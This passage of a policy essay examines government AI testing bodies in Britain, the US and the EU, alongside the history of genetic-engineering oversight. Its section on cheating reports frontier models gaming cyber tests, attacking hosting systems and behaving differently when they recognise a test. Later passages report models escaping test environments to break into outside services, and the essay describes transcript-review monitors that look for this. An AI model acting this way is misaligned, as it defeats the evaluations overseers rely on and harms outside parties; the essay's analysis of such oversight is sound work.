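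Oversight bodies that share testing tools can also share mistakes. A member of the UK institute's staff told Arcadia Impact that the US center had built its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from the library's public copy. If a copied test contains an error, two governments can get the same wrong result and take the agreement as confirmation. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the opposite danger, in which every government develops its own standards and companies face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Governments could avoid much of both problems by sharing the framework and writing some of the important tests separately.

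### What the choice of risks leaves out

Inspect can run almost any test, so what a government measures depends on which subjects it chooses. AISI's *Fourth progress report* lists four subjects for its first technical results, from tests in April 2024: cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous systems, meaning models that act on their own. The list does not include effects on society, one of the four priorities in the founding paper.

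Each subject needs its own experts, test questions and record of how earlier models performed. A regulator that later took over the institute's work could say how a new model's hacking skills compared with those of models from the previous several years. It would have no such record for bias or for the effects of chatbots on children, and could not produce one quickly. It might therefore concentrate on the dangers it could already measure, even if its statute gave it a wider remit.

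Other governments have made similar choices. The House bill on the US center includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models covers the same risks, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation. Governments have good reasons to begin with dangers that could kill many people, although the institutes also copy one another.

The timing of tests has a similar effect. Testing before release shows what a model can do in a controlled setting and lets the developer fix problems before the public can misuse the model. It shows little about how millions of people will use the model, how it will behave inside other companies' products, or what happens with models that a developer uses only internally. To learn about these, a regulator would need incident reports and inspections after release, which require different staff and probably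 legal powers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute depends too much on early access to new models. They want it to develop neglected subjects, such as AI verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They add that running fewer tests before release would free staff for this work. The institute's specialists would then have to spend less time on what they already do best.

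### When models cheat or recognise a test

Research in 2026 has also raised doubts about the tests. Every leading model that the UK institute tested in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise, including the one hosting them. The institute did not think this necessarily involved an intention to deceive, but it warned that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, but how a developer trained a model made a large difference.

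Other faults make models look weaker. For an earlier case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 test records and found refusals to attempt tasks and faults in tool use. A model that refuses to answer in a test of biological knowledge, for example, may still know the answer.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this limits what a regulator can achieve by demanding information. If a company keeps an ordinary algorithm secret, a court can largely solve the problem by ordering it to disclose how the algorithm works. If a model adjusts its behaviour when it detects a test, even full access to its internal parameters and training records does not solve the problem. Rost compared six arrangements, including the UK institute, and rated all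 of them himself. He concedes that the weaker results for advanced AI may reflect immature institutions as much as the abilities of the models. His argument that a legal right of access would not by itself make the institute's tests reliable does not depend on the ratings. The institute has no such right.

Testers have responded by reading the records of what a model did, as well as its score. The US center has too many records for people to read, so it gives them to several AI models with a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewing model rates its confidence that the tested model cheated from 1 to 10, and the center's published results count cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff of the two institutes have worked on a joint paper about such methods, with examples that use Inspect Scout, an addition to Inspect. According to AISI's *Analysis*, users can search for signs that a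 model knows it is being tested, though a search can find this awareness only if it leaves a trace in the record.

The testers have therefore responded to criticism of their method by adding to it, a clear case of layering. A statute that made testing before release the main duty of a new regulator would make a larger change harder. Officials might come to prefer monitoring after release, for instance, but the law could still require them to spend most of their effort on tests.

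### The American rules for genetic engineering

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a much older provisional body, shows what can happen to a method over decades. In 1973 biologists worried about recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genes from one species into another, and the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In a July 1974 letter, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments voluntarily. It also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee. NIH did so that October, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

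*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by NIH official Talbot, describes how quickly the committee worked. It first met the day after the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and agreed on a draft that December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public meeting on the draft, then issued the guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, each adding to the one before.

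| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work in airtight cabinets, through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

A second scale measured biological containment. Researchers at the lowest level, EK1, used a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. At EK2 and EK3 they used strains weakened further, for example by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory. The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level on both scales and banned a few experiments. Most universities already had a local biosafety committee, which now took on much of the supervision.

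Only institutions with NIH money had to comply with the guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend them to private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed about many provisions, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research spread without a federal law. Other federal agencies that funded the research, including the National Science Foundation, adopted them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of local residents, among them a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of evidence. In February 1977 the city allowed the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Several other towns and the states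 of New York and Maryland also made the guidelines compulsory. In 1980 NIH created a procedure for companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by the time Talbot wrote. Companies had reason to join, since an early producer of insulin or interferon benefited from being able to show that NIH had approved its plans.

The guidelines kept changing as they spread. At a workshop in 1977, experts agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not make the standard laboratory strain dangerous. In December 1978, NIH relaxed the rules and exempted the safest experiments. It also let anybody propose a change, which the committee would debate in public and vote on, and the rules then changed about every three months. NIH expanded the committee from 14 members, all scientists, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects.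 The containment levels survived these changes because officials could move an experiment from P3 to P2 without redesigning either level.

### The end of the American committee

In the 1980s the committee turned to gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulated medicines by statute, decided in 1984 that it would also regulate gene therapy products. In 1996 the NIH director proposed ending the committee. It survived, but by 1997 the FDA alone approved gene therapy trials and the committee only advised. The death of a trial participant, Jesse Gelsinger, in 1999 revived the committee's role for a time, and in 2000 NIH moved the committee's review of trials ahead of approval by local committees.

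The revival faded after NIH adopted new criteria in 2016, under which only 1 per cent of trials qualified for the committee's public review, compared with about 20 per cent in the past. In explaining the April 2019 amendment to the guidelines, NIH argued that federal and local bodies were duplicating one another's work. It ended the committee's review of individual trials and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which would advise on new biotechnologies in general. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, called this an elimination and dated the replacement to December 2019, when the new committee first met. Hammond is a critic of the change, but his description seems fairer than NIH's, because the committee had lost its main job.

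The successor lasted about six years. Its charter, in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, based the committee's authority on a clause about the NIH director's general powers. According to a news story reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the director emailed the members in May 2025 to say he was closing the committee, and they gave him their last report at a final meeting. This was probably the 29 September meeting announced in the Federal Register (2025).

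The local committees remain, as do the containment levels, which laboratories around the world now call biosafety levels 1 to 4. In September 2025, NIH began to modernise the 1976 guidelines, which it described as the source of the biosafety framework for much of today's research (NIH, 2025). It published a draft replacement on 19 August 2026 and took comments for two months (NIH, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*). The draft would keep the four levels, the local committees and the link to NIH funding, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026).

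The draft would greatly change the scope of the guidelines, which have always applied to a technique, recombinant DNA, because that was what alarmed scientists in 1974. It would instead cover known or potential biological hazards to human health, including natural disease agents and toxins, and would drop genetically modified plants. The existing guidelines cover experiments on modified harmless bacteria but not experiments on natural viruses, which can be far more dangerous and only some of which fall under other rules. NIH rewrote individual requirements every few months in the early years, but it kept this basic choice of scope for half a century. An AI regulator would repeat the pattern if it kept improving its tests for the dangers that concerned people in 2023 without reconsidering which dangers to test for.

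### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Britain made its own method compulsory much sooner and closed its first advisory body after only eight years. Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* (c. 1990) traces the method to a working party under Robert Williams, which wrote a code of practice and recommended that laboratories be required to notify the authorities of their work. Ministers set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976. Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, gives its terms of reference as advising researchers, keeping the risks under review and staying in contact with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

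The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already covered laboratories and allowed ministers to make detailed regulations, a power they used in 1978 to make notification compulsory. Inspectors could then judge a laboratory by the advisory group's guidance, which gave the guidance practical force even though the group had no powers of its own. When the group reviewed its guidelines in 1980, a minister told Parliament that the experiments would stay under the health and safety law whatever the group recommended (Hansard, 1980).

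By the early 1980s genetic manipulation was moving into industry, and experts thought the hazards smaller than they had feared. According to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, the education minister Peter Brooke announced that the government would abolish the group and that the Health and Safety Commission, the safety regulator's governing body, would appoint a new committee. The new committee took over in 1984, with Williams as its first chairman. In 1989 new regulations wrote the old guidance on risk assessment and local safety committees into law. Researchers had used the same four hazard groups since the advisory group's early guidance. Taylor thought the group's judgement had proved sound over time. He was secretary of the successor committee and so hardly neutral, but the regulations support him on the continuity.

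The 1989 regulations also covered the use of modified organisms in factories and fields. The 1978 regulations had covered only the making of these organisms, so oversight of their later use depended on voluntary notification. Britain closed this gap in eleven years, compared with about fifty for the American one, probably because its regulators had to enforce a legal definition and noticed sooner when it no longer fitted the work.

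British practice then influenced international rules. An official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) chaired the group of national experts that wrote the 1986 safety guidance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. European law on the contained use of modified organisms drew heavily on that guidance, so Britain later had to follow rules it had helped to shape. According to Imperial College London, a new committee replaced the 1984 one in 2004. HSE's *Guidance from the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification* carries a warning that two of its parts have not matched the regulations since October 2014, which shows that even in a statutory system, published guidance can stay in circulation long after the law changes.

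### Whether shared methods bind a later regulator

In both countries the government closed an advisory body without much disruption because laboratories, local committees and other agencies already used its method. Nobody had to rebuild a laboratory or retrain its staff. Sharing the method thus made the office easier to replace but entrenched the method.

The first part of this should apply to Inspect. If a government closed the UK institute, a new regulator could still copy the code, hire people who already knew it and read the old logs. The US center's tools remain available even while the administration withholds its assessments. But Inspect's licence does not cover everything a regulator would need. Tests that rely on secret knowledge about weapons are unlikely to be public, and companies would still have to agree to let the new body test their models. Somebody would also have to pay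 for maintenance, as the library's appeal to donors showed.

The answers to the four-question test differ for each part of the method. Inspect had competitors, including the frameworks that Apollo and METR gave up, and each new user makes leaving Inspect less attractive. But no successor body has inherited it yet, and Apollo chose it because it worked well in a trial. Liebowitz and Margolis would see nothing wrong with this outcome, and for now there is little reason to disagree.

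The containment levels are a stronger case. Successor bodies in both countries kept them, and P3 laboratories are expensive to build, so their owners have good reason to oppose a new classification. The levels also had a common origin, since scientists in both countries drew on the Asilomar conference and on older precautions for handling dangerous germs. P1 was what hospital laboratories already did. The levels probably lasted both because they were sensible and because they were expensive to replace, but the evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

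The choice of subjects may be the most binding, although it is the easiest to change on paper. The founding paper of 2023 shows that the UK institute had a wider list available. Adding a subject now means recruiting new experts and building a record of results from nothing, while existing teams ask for the same money. Cyberattacks and biological weapons would remain on any sensible list, so a common cause explains why governments keep them, but it does not explain why other subjects stay off the list. The American guidelines left out natural disease agents for fifty years, which suggests that such an omission can last without anybody having to defend it.

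## Access agreements with companies and ties with other governments

Anyone can download Inspect, but before a release only the developer has the model to be tested. No British or American law requires developers to share unreleased models with government testers. The UK institute and the US center get early access because companies agree to give it, whereas the European Union's AI Office can demand it by law. A successor to either the institute or the center would have to win the companies' agreement again or obtain the legal power to demand access.

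### How voluntary access works

Access usually begins with a short written understanding between the developer and the government, covering general terms such as confidentiality, joint research and the developer's intention to share major new models before release. The two sides then settle the details for each model, including which version the testers will see and for how long. The developer may switch off some safeguards so that the testers can learn what the model would do without them. Normally the testers use the model over a secure connection, while its parameters stay on the developer's computers. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

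The government learns about a dangerous ability before the public can use it. The company gets free testing from people who may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that its own staff do not. In 2025, the US center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Companies can also cite government tests in their safety documents and stay on good terms with people who might later regulate them.

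Either side can leave an access agreement without giving a reason. A company can send a model late, or not at all, and a government can stop testing. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the British government in July 2025 is not legally binding, so a minister could not take the company to court for breaking it.

The British arrangement was slow to start. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early access in June 2023, but in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had provided anything close to it. The following month, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which put staff near the main developers. Access then improved, which makes a law seem less urgent. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute already received recent leading models before release,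 and that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach.

### The American agreements since 2024

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results at the end of that year.

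The agreements did not depend on the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the testing continued. By May 2026 the center had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the administration's priorities and had added Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements have outlasted a change of president and the center's renaming in 2025, but their terms did not last long. An administration that wanted different terms asked the companies to renegotiate, and they did. If the early choice has had any lasting effect, it is the practice of asking companies for access.

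### The case that goodwill becomes a habit

A body that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid conflict. If it publishes a harsh finding, the developer might send the next model late, and the testers would lose more than they gained. Staff who work like this for years learn to settle disagreements privately, and companies come to expect it. A legislature could later give the same body the power to compel cooperation, but staff might hesitate to use it on companies that had always cooperated.

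Some British proposals would have written the institute's reliance on voluntary cooperation into law. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government planned around the start of 2025 to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. A think tank paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, proposes making the AI institute independent of ministers but keeping it from regulating, because regulation would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. This argument gets stronger the longer the AI institute works by consent, since it then has more trust to lose. Pierson described this pattern, in which switching to an alternative becomes harder over time.

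The history of British pollution control gives the argument some support. Parliament created the Alkali Inspectorate in 1863 to control acid fumes from chemical works. Its first head, the chemist Robert Angus Smith, preferred advising manufacturers to prosecuting them, and his successors kept to this approach for over a century. The inspectorate had legal powers from the start, so a lack of powers cannot explain its restraint. But acid emissions fell sharply in its early years, so later inspectors may have kept the approach because it worked.

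Defenders of early cooperation answer that regulators need technical knowledge to enforce rules, and that cooperation is the quickest way to get it. A legal right of access is little help to an inspector who does not know which version of a model to ask for, or cannot tell whether the developer has handed over a weakened one. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and its staff now know how several companies build and protect their models. A new regulator would need years to learn this from formal requests.

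In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and move to penalties only when persuasion fails. In their theory, companies listen to persuasion partly because they know the regulator can penalize them. The UK AI institute and the US center can persuade companies but cannot penalize them. Early cooperation is therefore good preparation for a body that will later get enforcement powers, but it is a weaker substitute for those powers if the body never gets them.

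### June 2026 as a test

The American government had relied on voluntary testing, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. Export controls allow the department to forbid sending a product abroad, or sharing it with foreign nationals, without a licence. A company that serves customers worldwide over the internet cannot easily stop only the exports, which is probably why the models became unavailable to everyone. They returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

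The center had little to do with any of this. The legal power belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department. Politico's list of the officials who discussed the government's first response to Mythos, as reported by Transformer, includes bureau head Jeffrey Kessler, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and three White House aides, but nobody from the center. The center's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

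These events count against the broad version of the lock-in argument. Nearly two years of voluntary agreements did not deter the American government from confronting one of its testing partners. The events are much weaker evidence about whether the center would hesitate to act, because it had no power to use.

The reply about knowledge was only partly right. Cooperation had produced the knowledge, but the officials who held the power were free to ignore the center's test results, and apparently did. A law could tie their decisions to those results, for example by requiring the Commerce Department to obtain the center's assessment before it restricts a model. But companies might then share less if they thought a voluntary test could lead to a ban.

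### The early-access framework

An executive order issued the same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to decline to take part.

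Transformer reported that the center was going to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was pursuing. Outsiders cannot easily check what became of this. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details.

Developers' cooperation with the US government has meanwhile become less voluntary, although Congress has passed no law on the subject. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The task force has no statutory basis, so the duty presumably rests on another agency's powers or on the companies' willingness to comply. A later statute could copy this practice as well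 as the center's original agreements.

### How Britain lost and regained access

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It gave two reasons. One was that American agencies should go first "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The other was to make sure that American systems were safe before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). This security reason makes some sense for models that can find unknown flaws in software, because whoever has the model first can repair its own systems first.

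The order of testing matters when time is short. If American agencies used the full 30 days and the British institute had to wait for them to finish, it would receive a model at about the same time as the public.

The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on Politico. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House may not have been the only cause of the trouble. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

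Neither the institute's agreements nor the memorandum on joint testing that the British and American governments had signed in April 2024 helped, and ministers turned to diplomacy. Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the developers and the American government "over the last few weeks" to retain access, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at meetings at the United Nations in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request.

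Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's first report, on 24 September, and the Telegraph's. The real gap may have been somewhat longer. Even so, ministers got the access back faster than a court could have enforced a legal right against a foreign company. This is a point in favour of the voluntary approach, although it depended on the Prime Minister's government having influence in Washington that month. The American government could make the same request again before the next big release.

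According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee noted that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's legal reach. A British access law would therefore need some way to influence companies abroad.

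### The clause in the British cyber bill

The government found a possible way to do this in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for companies that run essential services such as energy and water. It tabled a new clause on AI on 19 October, eight days after the Telegraph's report. Under the bill's general scheme, a company must give an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). These reports go to regulators and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

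Accounts of the new clause differ. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Two such incidents happened over the summer. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in the test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for the test's answers. During another test, a Meta model attacked an outside service. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, but no AI-specific UK rule would have required them to.

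Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, describes much wider powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The powers would reach abroad because a developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. This could apply even to the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

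Both descriptions may be accurate. The clause leaves the details to regulations that ministers would make under the act, and the government has promised to consult industry first. Even if current ministers used a broad power only for incident reports, their successors could use it for much more. Parliament can usually accept or reject such regulations but not amend them, so most of the debate about the power's scope would have to happen now. Smith complained that the Lords had only one real chance to examine the clause, because the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments.

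She also argued that more regulation could cost Britain access to the best models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The figures predate the clause, so they cannot show its effect, but they suggest that companies will keep products out of a market when they dislike its rules. By contrast, Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee thought the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and wanted it to cover more organisations.

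The clause is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. The clause is unlikely to be dropped at this point because the government proposed it.

The clause appears to create powers for ministers and the existing cyber regulators. The institute could be their natural source of expertise, but neither account describes a formal role for it. Britain may therefore gain its first compulsory powers over AI developers by extending a cyber security law, while the institute, with its hundred specialists, still has to ask for access. Stix expected governments to use existing legal texts in this way when something unexpected happened.

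### The international network

The governments that founded AI institutes also linked them to one another. Britain and Canada announced a partnership between their institutes in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, a group of governments promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired the network. They wanted a shared technical understanding of the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. The network was not based on a treaty, and any member could leave.

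The network's most practical work was joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. Choosing a public model meant that no company had to agree to give access, but also that the network never acquired a shared right to see unreleased models. Each government still depends on its own arrangements with developers. A later exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including their cyber skills and whether they leak sensitive information.

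In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American bodies had already done, and described a narrower aim of improving testing methods. This conversion was probably useful, because the Commerce Department had just told the US center to resist foreign rules it considered burdensome. An American administration could more easily stay in a network for measurement than in one that sounded like a step towards common regulation.

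The joint exercises, the working contacts between specialists and the common tools survived, including Inspect, which several of the institutes use. Efforts to agree on which risks matter and what to do about them now need another forum. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The September dispute showed that the network gives its members little protection. The United States belonged to it and still asked companies to withhold models from the country that coordinates it. British law may also favour a different group of partners. According to Telecompaper, the government's changes to the cyber bill would limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Japan, South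 Korea, Singapore and Kenya belong to the network but are outside this group. The limit would probably not cover what the institute learns by agreement, but it could prevent the cyber regulators from sharing their own reports with those four countries.

### What a later regulator would inherit

The four-question test gives a mixed result for voluntary access. Governments had alternatives at the start, such as the licences two American senators proposed or the compulsory powers the European Union chose.

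Switching to compulsion has probably become a little harder, because an institute that threatened its partners could lose informal help that no order can compel. But the European Union's legal demands on the largest developers have made switching easier, since a similar British demand would now require less new work from them than it would have in 2023. The House bill's limit on using companies' information for regulation could make switching much harder, but Congress has not yet enacted it.

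Neither body has a successor, so nobody knows whether one would keep asking companies for access instead of demanding it. Britain's embryology regulator, whose forerunner licensed clinics that had agreed to be inspected, has a much longer record on this point. For AI, the relevant evidence would be whether a regulator with the power to demand access ever uses it on a company that has cooperated for years.

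The institute's loss of access in September probably did not provoke the British clause in October's law, although the timing fits a reactive sequence in Mahoney's sense. The government justified the clause by incidents involving AI agents, and it would probably have wanted better reporting even if the institute had never lost access to a model.

Common causes explain much of the rest. Britain has to be careful with the leading developers because they are foreign and its economy needs their products. This was true before the institute existed, and a regulator that Parliament built from nothing would face the same constraint. In the United States, the companies' political influence has a similar effect, as the negotiations over Anthropic's models showed. If a future regulator seems too gentle with AI companies, these pressures are the first explanation to consider, before the agreements of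 2023 and 2024.

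## The European Union and South Korea: AI bodies written into law

The European Union and South Korea have already written their AI bodies into law and are the closest AI cases to a completed transition. But in both places, legislators had largely settled the law before the provisional body began work, so any resemblance between the body and the law may exist only because the same people designed both.

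### An office that opened before its law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no AI Office. National authorities would enforce the rules, coordinated by a board of their representatives. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, while the member states' governments preferred to keep the board. On 8 December 2023 negotiators compromised on an office inside the Commission that would supervise general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products.

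The European Commission set up the AI Office before the text of the AI Act was final. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) came into force on 21 February, "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations for the Act could begin. Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, notes that the member states approved the Act a week after the decision. Parliament approved it in March.

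The decision relied mostly on existing structures, staff and money. The Office became part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and came under its annual plan. Its officials were to come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The Digital Europe Programme, an existing funding scheme, paid for other staff and for operations. The Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, had already been running DG CONNECT's work on AI.

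### What the Act took over and what it added

The decision gave the Office tasks "stemming from the forthcoming Regulation", and the definition of the Office in the Act's *Article 3* (European Commission) refers back to the decision. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI.

| | Decision, January 2024 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Amendments, July 2026 |
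|---|---|---|---|
| The Office itself | Part of DG CONNECT | A function of the Commission; no directorate named | No change |
| General-purpose models | Develop tests, monitor, investigate and help prepare Commission decisions | Exclusive powers to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines | No change |
| AI systems built on those models | Monitor them, especially if one company makes both model and system | Power to supervise systems if one company makes both | Exclusive power, extended to company groups and very large platforms; inspections and daily penalties |
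| Codes of practice | Encourage and monitor them | Companies may rely on them until formal standards exist | Commission can no longer make a code generally binding |
| Resources | Redeployed staff and existing programme money | No guarantee | "Adequate resources", subject to the budget |
| Review | Commission may revise the decision | Evaluation of the Office by August 2028 | No change |

The Act kept the name and the position within the Commission that the decision had given the Office. It also kept the Office's core tasks: developing tests for general-purpose models, responding to alerts from a panel of scientists, and organising codes of practice. The Act added legal force, because the decision had let the Office investigate possible infringements before there were any rules for companies to infringe.

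The Act left out some of the decision. It does not mention DG CONNECT, so the Commission could apparently move the Office to another directorate by amending its own decision. The Office's task of supporting faster development and use of AI also rests mainly on the decision, although the Act contains some measures to help innovators. The Office's combination of promotion and enforcement probably reflects the directorate's earlier work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* listed six units in May 2026, of which only two, for regulation and for safety, mainly concern the Act's rules. The others cover research, innovation policy, AI for social purposes and AI in health.

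The main article on the AI Office, in the European Commission's *Article 64*, originally had only two sentences, which committed the Commission to developing expertise through the Office and required member states to make the Office's tasks easier. The Act also defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Under the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission holds the powers over models and must entrust the work to the Office, but it remains free to organise itself as it likes. The duties and powers are therefore much more firmly established in law than the Office. The Commission could rename or divide the Office but could not give up the powers without a new law.

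### How the Office uses its powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request documents and information and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can use independent experts and obtain access to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

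For a year, then, companies had legal duties that nobody could enforce, and the Office worked much as the UK institute does, by talking to developers. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assessed and reduced risks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said they would continue, perhaps more intensively, after August 2026. It would keep its formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough.

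This looks like the habit that critics of voluntary cooperation fear, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the 2026 amendments define a simple request as one that a company need not answer, but the company can be fined for a misleading answer. If the term means the same for models, the Office began with its mildest formal tool.

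Some politicians wanted the Office to be more assertive. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission could not yet penalise model developers. By late November it had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Four months is too short to show whether the Office will ever order a cooperative company to do something it does not want to do. Still, persuasion is more effective when a fine is possible, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued, and the Office has that advantage over its British and American counterparts.

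### The code of practice

The Act states what developers of general-purpose models must achieve but gives few details about how. Legislators expected the details to come from harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Standards take years to write, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime.

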